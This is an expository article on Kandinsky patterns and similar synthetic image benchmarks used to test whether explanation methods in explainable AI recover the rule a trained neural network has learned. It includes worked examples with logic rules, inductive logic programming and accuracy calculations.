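# Kandinsky patterns as tests of whether explanations state the rule a neural network has learned

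## What is a Kandinsky pattern, and what does it mean to explain one?

A Kandinsky pattern is a set of simple artificial images of coloured shapes that all share one property, which someone defined exactly before generating the images. The property can be as simple as "every object is yellow" or much more complex. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people, use these sets to test explanation methods. They train a neural network to separate members of the set from non-members, apply a method for explaining the network, and compare the explanation with the original property.

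*Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) introduced the images, a program that generates them, and three challenges for other researchers. The name comes from the painter Wassily Kandinsky (1866–1944), who taught at the Bauhaus and thought that yellow belongs with the triangle, blue with the circle, and red with the square. Later experiments mostly failed to support this theory. The test images borrow his plain shapes and colours but do not depend on the theory.

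### Figures, statements and patterns

The proposal rests on three definitions. A Kandinsky figure is a square image containing between 1 and n geometric objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and a position. The objects do not overlap or extend past the border, and a human observer must be able to recognise each one and tell it from the others. A later restatement, *KANDINSKYPatterns* (Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller, 2021), limits n to the number of objects a computer can handle or a person can still distinguish.

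Whoever builds a test also chooses which shapes, colours and numbers of objects to allow, and that choice fixes the universe of possible figures. Müller and Holzinger's illustrations use circles, squares and triangles in red, blue and yellow, with four objects per figure. Three shapes and three colours give nine kinds of object. If repeats are allowed and size and position are ignored, there are 495 ways to choose four objects from these nine kinds. Anyone can therefore check a rule about shape and colour alone by going through all 495 combinations, but rules about position involve many more cases.

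A statement about a figure k is either a mathematical function s(k) that returns 1 or 0, or a sentence in ordinary language that is true or false of k. If the statement is a program, its output may depend only on the figure. Sentences are less precise, and Müller and Holzinger remark that people always evaluate them in some context. For instance, their running example requires two pairs of objects with the same shape, where one pair also agrees in colour, the other pair differs in colour, and the pairs have no object in common. Four circles, two of them red, one blue and one yellow, satisfy this sentence, although most readers will picture something like two circles and two squares.

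A Kandinsky pattern, finally, is the set of all figures in the universe for which a given statement is true:

K = { k : s(k) = 1 }

Müller and Holzinger call the statement that defines a pattern the ground truth. It is the label rule, which determines which figures count as positive. Two statements are equivalent if and only if they define patterns containing the same figures, so equivalence depends on the universe of figures but not on the statements' wording or length. If every figure has exactly four objects, "at least three objects are circles" and "at most one object is not a circle" are equivalent. If figures can have five objects, the statements are not equivalent, because a figure with three circles and two squares satisfies the first but not the second. A researcher who generates only four-object figures therefore cannot tell which of the two a network computes.

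A hypothesis h and a label rule gt disagree on the figures in the set (K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h), where the backslash means "in the first pattern but not in the second". The hypothesis is equivalent to the label rule exactly when this set is empty. A single figure in this set refutes the hypothesis, whether the hypothesis is too broad or too narrow.

### Two problems with different targets

A network trained on a limited number of labelled figures computes a yes-or-no function, the learned function, which may differ from the label rule on figures that nobody has tried. The stated rule is the rule that an explanation method gives as its account of the network.

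Müller and Holzinger pose two problems side by side. In Problem 1, the researcher must explain a pattern without being given the label rule, knowing only whether each of a limited number of figures belongs to the pattern. In Problem 2, the researcher must write an easily understood sentence that is equivalent to the machine's classification algorithm. The two problems have different correct answers. A solution to Problem 1 must match the label rule, which researchers call rule recovery. A solution to Problem 2 must match the learned function, including the network's errors. This is measured by fidelity, the share of figures on which the stated rule and the network give the same output. A single stated rule can solve both problems only if the network has learned the label rule perfectly.

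Müller and Holzinger do not use the word "explanation" strictly in the 2019 text. In one place they allow that, for a machine learning algorithm, the successful classifier itself can count as the explanation, which is the weakest of the three uses of the word.

### What a rule may be about

Label rules combine simpler concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Müller and Holzinger sort these concepts into five kinds, from simplest to most complex, in a list they describe as incomplete. The simplest are the attributes used to define a figure, as in "the object is a red triangle". The second kind covers existence, number and comparisons of quantity. Their example requires four red triangles and more yellow objects than circles, which is only possible in figures with at least five objects. Spatial concepts describe arrangement, either absolute (red objects are on the left side) or relative (yellow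 objects are below blue squares). Gestalt concepts, named after the German psychology of how people perceive wholes, include grouping, symmetry and closeness, as when objects form a ring. Domain concepts need outside knowledge, as when a viewer recognizes a group of objects as a flower.

The order of the list matters for testing because a label rule is easiest to specify exactly at the lower end. A few lines of code can check whether a figure has more yellow objects than circles. Before code can check whether some objects form a ring, somebody has to choose how far an object may stray from the circle, and "flower" requires even more choices. In *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*, Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller found that most human explanations of the images also drew on the lower end, relying on properties of single objects and on their number.

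### The three challenges

For each challenge, Müller and Holzinger supply positive figures, figures outside the pattern, and a third set of near misses, which satisfy a similar but wrong rule and break the label rule. They call the near misses "almost true" or "counterfactual", but in the same paper they also use "counterfactual" for non-examples in general. In *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022) use the term only for slight variations on a positive figure and call plainly different figures "false".

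In the first challenge, Objects and Shapes, small objects are arranged to form big shapes. A big shape contains no small objects of its own type, so a big triangle contains no small triangles. Big squares contain only blue and red objects, big triangles only yellow and red, and big circles only yellow and blue. Müller and Holzinger ask which learning algorithms can classify these figures, and which layers and regions of the network correspond to "small", to "big" and to the restrictions on membership and colour. In the 2021 restatement, Holzinger and colleagues replace "layers and regions" with "feature embeddings", the internal numerical codes a network assigns to its input, because, they argue, layers are parts of an architecture and do not correspond to concepts. They add that the codes for different concepts may be entangled.

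Even with a rule this explicit, a small omission can change which figures satisfy it. Müller and Holzinger's *Challenge 1* (2024), a catalogue entry for the data set, leaves out the colour conditions, so a big square with a small yellow circle in it satisfies the catalogue's version of the rule but breaks the full one. Anyone who scored a method against the catalogue wording would mark the correct rule as too narrow.

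The second challenge, Nine Circles, uses figures with nine circles in a regular grid. The third, Blue and Yellow Circles, uses blue and yellow circles of equal size. Müller and Holzinger don't state the label rule for either challenge in words, so the solver has only the images. Both challenges ask the solver to explain the pattern "in an algorithmic way", by which Müller and Holzinger mean training a network that classifies the figures correctly, and to explain it in natural language. Holzinger and colleagues say the third challenge is thought to be the hardest. They compare it with Bongard-LOGO, a collection of visual puzzles, because in both a viewer may have to see many small objects as one form before any rule becomes visible.

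Although half of these tasks are classification tasks, Müller and Holzinger write that their main aim is to explain a successful classification in statements that people can understand, not to evaluate learning algorithms. The 2021 text repeats this sentence almost word for word. On this view, even a network's perfect classification still has to be explained. However, in a short piece for ERCIM News, Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller recommend the patterns as an "IQ-Test for machines", which suggests ranking the machines.

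### Explaining in concepts instead of pixels

A concept here is a property or relation that a person can name. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2023), in *Toward human-level concept learning*, give "red" as an example of a concrete concept and "dog" as an example of an abstract one. Finzel and colleagues distinguish concepts from raw features and include relations among concepts, such as the spatial relationship between two cells in a medical image. In a Kandinsky figure, the raw features are pixel values, and the concepts include "red", "triangle" and "left of". A concept-based explanation explains a network's decisions in terms of such concepts.

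The more common kind of explanation for an image classifier is an attribution map, an image that marks how much each pixel or region contributed to a decision. In the version Müller and Holzinger describe, a heatmap shows which pixels one would have to change to make the network rate the image as more or less like the predicted class. Grad-CAM, which they cite, uses the gradients of a class score at the network's final convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the important regions.

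Suppose a network has learned the two-pairs rule, and consider a figure with two red circles, a blue square and a yellow square. The figure is positive, and since the rule involves all four objects, a good map should highlight all four. If the yellow square is painted blue, both pairs match in colour and the figure becomes negative, but all four objects still matter. The two maps could look much the same even though the answer has changed, because the figures differ in the relation between two colours, and a map of regions cannot show relations. Finzel and colleagues warn more generally that visualisations may not be expressive enough for complex relational data.

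Concept activation vectors, an intermediate method that Müller and Holzinger also cite, measure how sensitive a prediction is to a user-defined concept. They show how important "red" or "circle" is, but not how the concepts combine, which is all that the two-pairs rule specifies.

Concept-based explanation requires someone to supply the concepts, a drawback that attribution maps don't have. If a network relies on the total coloured area of the figure and nobody has provided a concept for area, any combination of the available concepts can at best approximate what the network does.

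### Rules with and without variables

A rule joins concepts with logic, and the kind of logic affects how long the rule is when written out. Take the rule "the figure contains two objects that agree in shape and in colour". Propositional logic uses "and", "or" and "not" to join fixed statements that are true or false, such as "object 1 is red". Writing the rule this way for a four-object figure means listing every case: objects 1 and 2 are both red circles, or objects 1 and 2 are both red squares, and so on. Four objects make six pairs, and each pair can match as any of nine kinds of object, so there are 54 cases. Five objects make ten pairs, which gives 90 cases.

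First-order logic has variables that stand for any object, and predicates, which are symbols for properties and relations, such as red(X) or left_of(X,Y). In the notation of Prolog, a programming language built on logic, the whole rule is a single clause:

```
positive(F) :- contains(F,X), contains(F,Y), different(X,Y),
               shape(X,S), shape(Y,S), colour(X,C), colour(Y,C).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables. A figure F is positive if it contains an object X and a different object Y that have the same shape S and the same colour C. Repeating the variables S and C covers all 54 cases. Without the condition different(X,Y), X and Y could be the same object, and every figure would be positive.

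The part before ":-" is the head of the clause, and the part after it is the body. Finzel and colleagues give the general form as the Horn clause A₀ ← A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ, which means that the conclusion A₀ holds if every condition in the body holds. A clause with an empty body is a fact, such as colour(a,red).

In a universe with a fixed number of objects and a finite list of attributes, the propositional version defines the same pattern as the single clause, so the two are equally correct under the equivalence condition. But a person can take in one clause more easily than 54 cases, and the clause also applies unchanged to figures with seven objects or green objects.

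### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a family of methods that learn such clauses from positive examples, negative examples, and background knowledge, meaning facts that describe each example. The methods output a set of rules that should cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. Four toy figures with two objects each are enough to illustrate the procedure.

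| Figure | Left object | Right object | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | red circle | red circle | positive |
| f2 | blue square | blue square | positive |
| f3 | red circle | red square | negative |
| f4 | red circle | blue circle | negative |

The background knowledge for f1 would contain facts such as contains(f1,a), shape(a,circle), colour(a,red) and left_of(a,b). Aleph, the ILP program that Finzel and colleagues use, works in four steps. First, it picks an example to generalise, here f1. Second, it builds the most specific clause that describes the example in a syntax the user has defined. For f1, this clause describes two different objects that are both circles, are both red, have the same shape and the same colour, and are placed with one left of the other. Third, it looks for a more general clause that still covers f1. Finally, it removes every example the new clause covers and repeats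 the process with the remaining examples.

The negatives matter in the third step. "Two red objects" fails because it covers f3 as well as f1, and "two circles" fails because it covers f4. "Two objects alike in colour" also covers f3, and "two objects alike in shape" also covers f4. "Two red circles" excludes both negatives but doesn't cover f2, so it would need a second clause, "two blue squares". "Two objects alike in both shape and colour" covers both positives and neither negative, so the search can stop.

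The four figures do not prove the general clause right, because the pair of narrower clauses fits them equally well. The general clause is favoured by a preference for covering more examples with fewer clauses. A fifth figure, two yellow triangles, would rule out the narrow pair if it were positive and the general clause if it were negative. The outcome depends just as much on the background knowledge. Without the colour facts, f1 and f4 have identical descriptions, so no clause can separate them.

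Whoever generates a Kandinsky figure already knows every object in it. According to the documentation of the *app kandinsky pattern generator*, the original software, one can tell for each figure whether it belongs to the pattern and why. *The KANDY Benchmark* (2024), which describes a later generator of tasks inspired by Kandinsky patterns, also provides the classification rules along with the ground truth.

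The labels can come from the label rule or from a neural network, and the learned clause describes whichever source is used. If they come from the label rule, ILP is solving Problem 1 and no network is involved. To explain a network, the researcher replaces the label column with the network's own outputs. Suppose the network has learned to use only colour and classifies f3 as positive. The same search, run on those outputs, returns "two objects alike in colour", which correctly describes the network but not the pattern.

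## Why test explanations on artificial images?

In the toy example, we can see the network's error because we know the label rule and can compare the learned clause with it. Photographs come without such a rule. Suppose a network sorts photographs of farm animals into cows and sheep. The people who labelled the photographs can recognise a cow, but none of them could write down a condition on the image that is true of every cow and false of every sheep. If an explanation method reports that the network relies on the shape of the head, a reader can do little more than judge whether this sounds sensible. A reader who expects heads to matter will approve of the explanation even if the network actually relies on the grass.

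### What nobody can check on a photograph

A classifier could realistically learn to rely on grass, because objects and surroundings go together in photographs. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite earlier findings that good image classifiers miss a cow on a beach and detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on the backgrounds of photographs still classified around 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) addresses classifiers that still fail badly because of backgrounds by combining each foreground with many different backgrounds during training.

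Checking whether an explanation highlights the object in a photograph is an unreliable way to test an explanation method. If an attribution map for a cow photograph highlights the grass, the method may be faulty, or it may be right about a network that uses the grass. Arras and colleagues point out that a common family of tests doesn't account for the second possibility. In the "pointing game", for example, a method succeeds if the pixel it rates highest lies inside the object the network named, so a method that correctly shows a reliance on grass fails. Pointing at the centre of every image does well in this game because the object is usually there.

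Other tests avoid the assumption by altering the image. The researcher overwrites pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the network's performance drops. But the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Retraining the network on altered images solves this problem, but the researcher is then testing a different network from the one that needed explaining. Many researchers don't test their explanations. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) cites a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence.

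### What a generator settles

Researchers who use artificial images write the rule for labelling them before making any images, and they record every object's properties. They can therefore test separately whether a network tells red from blue and whether it combines colour with shape correctly. In photographs, people would have to label these properties by hand, and they would disagree about what counts as "large" or "near".

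The largest practical gain from artificial images is probably that researchers can make counterexamples on demand. Someone who suspects that a network relies on grass to recognise cows has to find photographs of cows on beaches, whereas someone working with a Kandinsky pattern can generate images to test any particular suspicion. Müller and Holzinger do this for their two-pairs rule. The hypothesis "two pairs of objects with the same shape" is too broad. Two red circles with two blue squares fit it but break the rule, which requires the objects in one pair to differ in colour. The hypothesis "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too narrow, because it excludes two red squares with a blue circle and a yellow circle, which belong to the pattern.

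A generator can also create or remove correlations. In one data set in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the task is to identify the brightness level of a small square, and the brightness of the background is a misleading clue. The test images balance the combinations of square and background brightness, so using the background does not improve a model's accuracy on them.

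A label rule can introduce correlations of its own, so generating the images does not guarantee control over them. For example, a rule might make a figure positive if two of its objects agree in both shape and colour. If each figure has four objects and there are three shapes and three colours, every single-colour figure is positive, because at least two of its objects must share a shape. A network could learn "all one colour means positive" and be right about every such figure. The test designer cannot balance these figures with single-colour negatives, because none exist, and can only leave them out. The image generator also does not determine which function the network learns.

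### One figure, four rules

Knowing the label rule also makes it easy to see how much an attribution map leaves out. Imagine a figure with three red circles on the left and one blue square on the right, and a network that classifies it as positive. The network might follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Changes that would make the figure negative |
|---|---|
| Exactly three objects are circles | Turn any circle into a square, or the square into a circle |
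| The number of circles is odd | Turn any circle into a square, or the square into a circle |
| No object is yellow | Paint any one object yellow |
| Every circle is left of every square | Move any circle to the far right, or the square to the far left |

Under each of these rules, all four objects matter, so the ideal map highlights all of them. A viewer can't read the number three off the map, or tell "exactly three" from "an odd number". The third rule depends on yellow, but the figure has no yellow region to highlight. The fourth depends on a relation between objects, which the map doesn't show, as in the two-pairs example. Someone could work out the rule by comparing maps for many figures, but it would be that person's hypothesis about the network and would need its own test.

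*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates the problem with handwritten digits. In the training images each digit has its own colour, and in the test images the colours are shuffled or inverted. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 23% on the test set, so it had evidently learned the colours. The researchers then made a Grad-CAM map for a zero that the network classified as a nine because it had the colour of the training nines. The map highlights the digit, as it should whether a network uses colour or shape, so only someone who already knows how the colours were distributed in training can tell what went wrong.

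### Which words an explanation needs

Stating a rule in words requires a vocabulary, and one way to choose it is to see which concepts people use. In *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*, Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller report preliminary results from an online study in which 271 participants explained Kandinsky images. Most explanations relied on properties of single objects and on the number of objects. Comparisons such as "more" or "bigger" were significantly less likely, and the location of objects played almost no role.

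Attributes and counts are therefore the natural core of a vocabulary for explanations that people will read, but a network may use properties that people in the study rarely mentioned. An image classifier receives a grid of pixels, for example, so it has information about position from the start. Because people rarely mention location, they would be unlikely to notice if the vocabulary had no "left of". It seems better to give the search a wide vocabulary and use the human preferences afterwards to choose between rules that fit the network equally well.

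The ranking may also depend on the images. People have no reason to mention location when explaining a pattern that does not involve it, so a study with more spatial patterns could well produce more spatial explanations.

### Tests with known regions

Kandinsky patterns are one of several families of artificial tests, which differ in the ground truth they provide. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, which provides the regions of an image that should matter. It uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids with questions such as "How many small spheres are there?" CLEVR represents each question as a small program that runs on a description of the scene, so Arras and colleagues could trace which objects the program needs and mark their pixels.

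Arras and colleagues' test set has 10,000 images with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several. All objects stand on the same plain grey surface, so the background contains no clue to the answer. Because different questions about one image concern different objects, a good method has to produce different maps for those questions. Arras and colleagues trained a network on the original CLEVR questions and applied ten explanation methods to it. They scored each map by the share of its total relevance that fell inside the marked region, and by the share of its highest-rated pixels that fell there.

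Some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons of the same kinds of method. The later journal version covers eleven methods. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, a notice about that version from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Samek says Layer-wise Relevance Propagation was among the best. This method passes the network's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. Samek helped develop it, so a comparison by an outside group would be welcome.

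The marked region is derived from the question's program, but a network may reach the answer in a different way. Holzinger and colleagues note that some systems gave the expected answers on CLEVR without necessarily following the intended steps. A map that accurately showed a different route to the answer would score badly. A map can also score perfectly on a counting question by highlighting three spheres, without showing how the network got from the spheres to the answer "three".

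### Tests with known pixels

XAI-TRIS, by Clark and colleagues, uses artificial images in which the pixels that carry information about the class are known. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like Tetris pieces, on a noisy background. There are four classification problems. In the first, which is linear, a T appears near the top left in one class and an L near the bottom right in the other. The second is a version of the first that combines the shapes with the background by multiplication instead of addition. In the third, the shape can appear anywhere and in four orientations. In the fourth, called XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match. Each problem uses three kinds of background (plain noise, smoothed noise and photographs), which makes twelve scenarios.

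Smoothing the noise matters because it makes neighbouring pixels share some of it. Suppose pixel A lies on the shape and contains signal plus noise, while pixel B lies just outside and contains only the same noise. B alone carries no information about the class, but subtracting it from A leaves the clean signal, so a good network will use B. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable.

Clark and colleagues count B as unimportant and mark down any method that highlights it, so a map that includes B can be faithful to the network and still be wrong by their standard. They argue that people who consult a map often expect to see features that are truly related to the class, and they consider fidelity a subjective or potentially circular criterion. In effect, they score maps against the labels rather than the learned function. That is reasonable in medicine, for example, where a doctor hopes to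 learn about the disease, but it is a poor way to find out what a particular network does. They acknowledge that a network may correctly use only some of the informative pixels, and they chose measures that penalise false highlights more than omissions.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods. As they had expected, smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. In the third problem and the XOR problem with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a standard edge-finding tool that has no access to the network. The convolutional network reached 100% test accuracy in both scenarios, so classification errors do not explain the low scores. An edge filter can easily pick out a crisp shape on a blurred background, but a method that can inspect the network ought to do at least as well. Clark and colleagues also found that different architectures could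 solve the same problem but produce very different maps.

Their marking scheme has the same limits as the maps in the four-rule example. In the linear problem, the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L, so they had to count an empty patch of background as important. In the XOR problem, the correct map is the same for every image regardless of class, so a method could get a perfect score with a map that doesn't show what separates the classes.

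The tables in the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* remove an uncertainty that all the image tests share, which is whether the network has learned the label rule. Each table has 12 yes-or-no features and contains every possible combination exactly once, which makes 4,096 rows. Known Boolean functions determine the labels. A network that classifies every row correctly must compute the label rule, since there are no other inputs on which it could differ. Even so, the Würzburg researchers found that the task was not easy for the explanation methods they tried.

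### Tests with a planted false clue

In CLEVR-Hans, a data set that Stammer and colleagues built from CLEVR scenes, researchers know one mistake that a network is likely to make. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the questioner's body language. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder. All the large cubes in that class are grey during training, so "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits the training images as well as the real rule does. Grey is the confounder, a feature that accompanies the class in training but isn't part of its definition. In the test images the cubes have other colours, so the two rules give different answers. The smaller version of the data set has three classes and 13,500 images, and the larger has seven classes and 31,500 images.

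Many earlier data sets of this type put the false clue in a separate place, such as a patch in the corner of the image, where an attribution map can show that the network uses it. Here the false clue is the cube's grey colour, which occupies the same pixels as the cube, so a map highlights the cube whether or not the network uses its colour.

Stammer and colleagues therefore built a model that first turns the image into a table, with one row per object and entries for properties such as shape, size, material and colour, and then classifies the table. They computed importance scores for the table's entries instead of for pixels. An importance score on "grey" exposes the confounder directly, and a user can respond with an instruction such as "never use colour". They report that these explanations identified confounders that visual explanations alone could not, and that the feedback steered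 the model away from them. However, the model had learned to rely on the confounder before it received feedback, so reasoning over named concepts did not prevent the error. The explanation also shows only that "large", "cube" and "grey" matter in this scene, not how they combine into a rule.

### Switching a correlation on and off

A data set in which a confounder is always present can test whether an explanation method finds it. Testing whether the confounder changes the method's output requires two data sets that differ only in the confounder. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, generated such data for German traffic signs. In the correlated version, each sign appears in its most probable surroundings, so a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the uncorrelated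 version, the surroundings are random. Each version has three degrees of camera variation, which makes six data sets, each with 82 classes and 90,200 images.

Researchers trained three types of network on each data set and measured the share of the attribution that fell on the sign. It is commonly assumed that a healthy classifier relies on the object and a faulty one on the background. With Kernel SHAP, a method that estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions, networks trained on uncorrelated data had the higher share on the sign in eight of nine comparisons. The differences were small, at most 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Grad-CAM, the result was the same in seven of nine comparisons, with differences of up to 0.128. The two methods gave opposite results in three of the nine comparisons. In the one of these three with the largest differences,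 the share under Kernel SHAP was 0.659 without the correlation and 0.633 with it, while under Grad-CAM it was 0.547 without and 0.587 with.

The background share also changed for a reason unrelated to false clues. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the Kernel SHAP share on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080, more than it had risen when the correlation was removed on the full set. They explain this by arguing that a network with several shapes to distinguish has to use the boundary between sign and background. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes instead of 82, so shape may not be the whole reason. Either way, a low share on the sign is weak evidence that a network has learned a false clue.

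It is also debatable whether this clue should be called false. On test images with the same correlation, networks trained with it were slightly but consistently more accurate than those trained without it, and Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself. The background didn't seriously mislead any network in their experiment, so the experiment can't show how the maps would look if it had. Every network stayed above 99% accuracy, and training on correlated images lowered accuracy on uncorrelated test images by less than a tenth of a percentage point compared with training on uncorrelated images.

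## Does high accuracy show that a network has learned the rule?

It would have been hard to tell from the accuracy scores alone which networks in the traffic-sign experiment had trained with the background correlation. Accuracy is the share of test figures on which the network's output agrees with the label rule. A high score means the two rarely disagree on figures like those in the test, but many different rules can agree with the label rule that often. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) attributes the problem to data sets that don't fully specify the boundary between classes. Many models can classify such a data set accurately, and researchers need explanations to find out which of them they have trained.

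High accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the rule. The strength of the evidence depends on the test figures, and for a small pattern anyone can calculate the effect of choosing different ones.

### Three comparisons

Accuracy compares the learned function with the label rule, fidelity compares the stated rule with the learned function, and rule recovery compares the stated rule with the label rule. If two of these comparisons show perfect agreement over the whole universe of figures, the third must too. Since every answer is yes or no, the stated rule mislabels a figure only when it agrees with a wrong answer from the network or disagrees with a right one. If it disagrees with a wrong answer, it labels the figure correctly. If a network has 99% accuracy and its explanation has 99% fidelity on the same test figures, we can therefore conclude only that the stated rule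 and the label rule agree on at least 98% of those figures.

Researchers disagree about what explanations should be compared with. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the ground truth of the process that generated the data from that of the model's behaviour. They use the model's behaviour, so they count an explanation as correct if it describes what the model does, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. Clark and colleagues made the opposite choice and scored maps against the labels. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), which converts trained networks into trees to obtain ground-truth explanations, warns that an explanation can fit the model and still differ from what the data set would lead a researcher to expect.

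### The two-pairs rule in numbers

The sums below are a worked example, not experimental results. They use the two-pairs rule from Müller and Holzinger. Two objects of the same shape form a matching pair if they have the same colour and a mixed pair if they don't. The label rule requires one matching pair and one mixed pair. The broad hypothesis requires two pairs and ignores colour. The narrow hypothesis requires a mixed pair of triangles and a matching pair of circles.

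As before, ignoring size and position leaves 495 combinations of four objects. We assume for now that the two pairs differ in shape. There are three ways to choose the two shapes, and each pair can have six colourings, three matching and three mixed. The broad hypothesis therefore covers 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 combinations. The label rule covers 3 × (3 × 3 + 3 × 3) = 54, and the narrow hypothesis covers 3 × 3 = 9. The 54 combinations that satisfy the broad hypothesis but not the label rule are near misses. Half have two matching pairs, and the rest have two mixed pairs.

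Suppose a network computes the broad hypothesis without error. A tester gives it equal numbers of positives and negatives, with the positives drawn evenly from the 54 combinations that satisfy the label rule and the negatives drawn evenly from the 441 that break it. The network gets every positive right but wrongly accepts 54 of the 441 negative combinations, so it gets 87.8% of negatives right and scores 93.9% overall. If the tester uses only near misses as negatives, the same network gets every negative wrong and scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

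The table gives the scores of four possible networks on three tests. Half the figures in each test are positives, and the tests differ only in where the negatives come from.

| What the network computes | Combinations accepted | All 441 negatives | All 54 near misses | Only the 27 with two matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule | 54 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two pairs (broad) | 108 | 93.9% | 50% | 50% |
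| Two pairs, at least one mixed | 81 | 96.9% | 75% | 100% |
| Mixed triangles, matching circles (narrow) | 9 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The narrow network scores the same on every test because it never accepts a negative. All its errors are on positives, where it accepts only 9 of the 54 combinations. A varied set of positives can reveal the errors of a network like this, but near misses cannot.

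Accuracy also depends on the balance between positives and negatives. If the tester draws evenly from all 495 combinations, 11% of the figures are positive. A network that labels every figure negative scores 89.1%, the same as the broad network, while the narrow network scores 90.9%.

Other assumptions change the numbers only a little. If a generator picks each of the four objects independently, some combinations become more common than others, and on ordinary negatives the broad network scores 93.2% and the narrow one still scores 58.3%. The reading of the rule matters slightly more. Its literal wording allows all four objects to share a shape, which changes the counts to 153 for the broad hypothesis, 81 for the label rule and 9 for the narrow hypothesis. On ordinary negatives, the broad network's score then falls to 91.3% and the narrow network's to 55.6%.

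### A trained network with 99.95%

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found a gap of this kind in a real network. The task was to tell whether a contour made of three to nine straight segments was closed or open. The images also contained a few short stray lines as distractors, and all the lines were black on a grey background. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network already trained on photographs, reached 99.95% accuracy after further training on these images. People, who had to say which of two images contained the closed contour, reached 88%.

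The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants of the images without retraining it. It did well on contours with more segments and on images without distractors. Its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines changed colour or width, although people did as well on white lines as on black ones. The network therefore hadn't learned a concept of closedness that also covers white lines. These failures are weaker evidence about what it detected in the original images, because a network could detect closedness perfectly in black lines of one width and still fail on anything else.

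In another experiment, on the original images, Funke and colleagues trained BagNet-33, a network that can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so can never follow a contour all the way round. It still reached close to 90% accuracy. Its heatmaps pointed to a clue that the designers had left in by accident. The distractors consisted only of long segments, so a short segment with a loose end had to belong to an open contour. ResNet-50 probably didn't depend heavily on this clue, since it did well on images with shorter distractors, where BagNet-33 failed. Funke and colleagues did not establish what ResNet-50 used instead. They also concede that it is just as hard to prove that a network lacks a concept, because systems with similar underlying competence can perform differently.

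Researchers still infer a network's method from its accuracy. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests class activation maps, the family of attribution maps that includes Grad-CAM, on circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, placed over busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The models reach around 99% accuracy. From this the paper infers that they classify by the foreground shape, and it takes the whole shape as the correct map. If the scenes carry no information about the class, the accuracy is good evidence that the models don't rely on the background. But it is weak evidence that they use the whole shape, because one corner is enough to tell a triangle from a square or a circle, and a bit of the interior shows whether the shape is filled. An accurate map of a network that worked this way would cover only a small part of the shape and score poorly.

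### Choosing figures that separate the rules

Near misses are the most direct remedy, but somebody has to think of the wrong rule first. Müller and Holzinger's counterexample of two red circles with two blue squares has two matching pairs. If a tester made only near misses of that sort, a network that had learned "two pairs, at least one mixed" would score 100%, as the last column of the table shows. Catching that error requires near misses with two mixed pairs, which the tester would think to make only if they already suspected it.

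Testers can also hold combinations back from training. There are six possible arrangements, depending on which shape forms the mixed pair and which forms the matching pair, and each covers nine combinations. Suppose the training set leaves out every figure with mixed squares and matching circles but includes the other five arrangements. A network that has learned to compare colours within any pair will accept the missing figures in the test, while one that has learned the five arrangements separately will reject them but still classify 486 of the 495 combinations correctly, or 98.2%.

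A test can withhold too much from the training set. If the training positives include only mixed triangles with matching circles, the narrow hypothesis fits the training data as well as the label rule does. A network that then fails on squares hasn't learned the label rule, but its failure isn't evidence that such a network couldn't learn the rule from better examples.

Changing one object at a time requires the least guesswork about which error to look for. Take a positive figure with two red circles, a blue square and a yellow square. A tester can give one object a new shape in eight ways and a new colour in eight ways. Each change of shape breaks up a pair, so the figure becomes negative under both the label rule and the broad hypothesis. Six of the eight colour changes make the figure negative under the label rule. The other two paint one of the squares red, so the squares still differ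 in colour and the figure stays positive. Under the broad hypothesis, the figure stays positive after any colour change. If a network classifies the figure as positive after all eight colour changes, it has not learned the label rule, and the tester can see that it ignores colour, at least in this figure.

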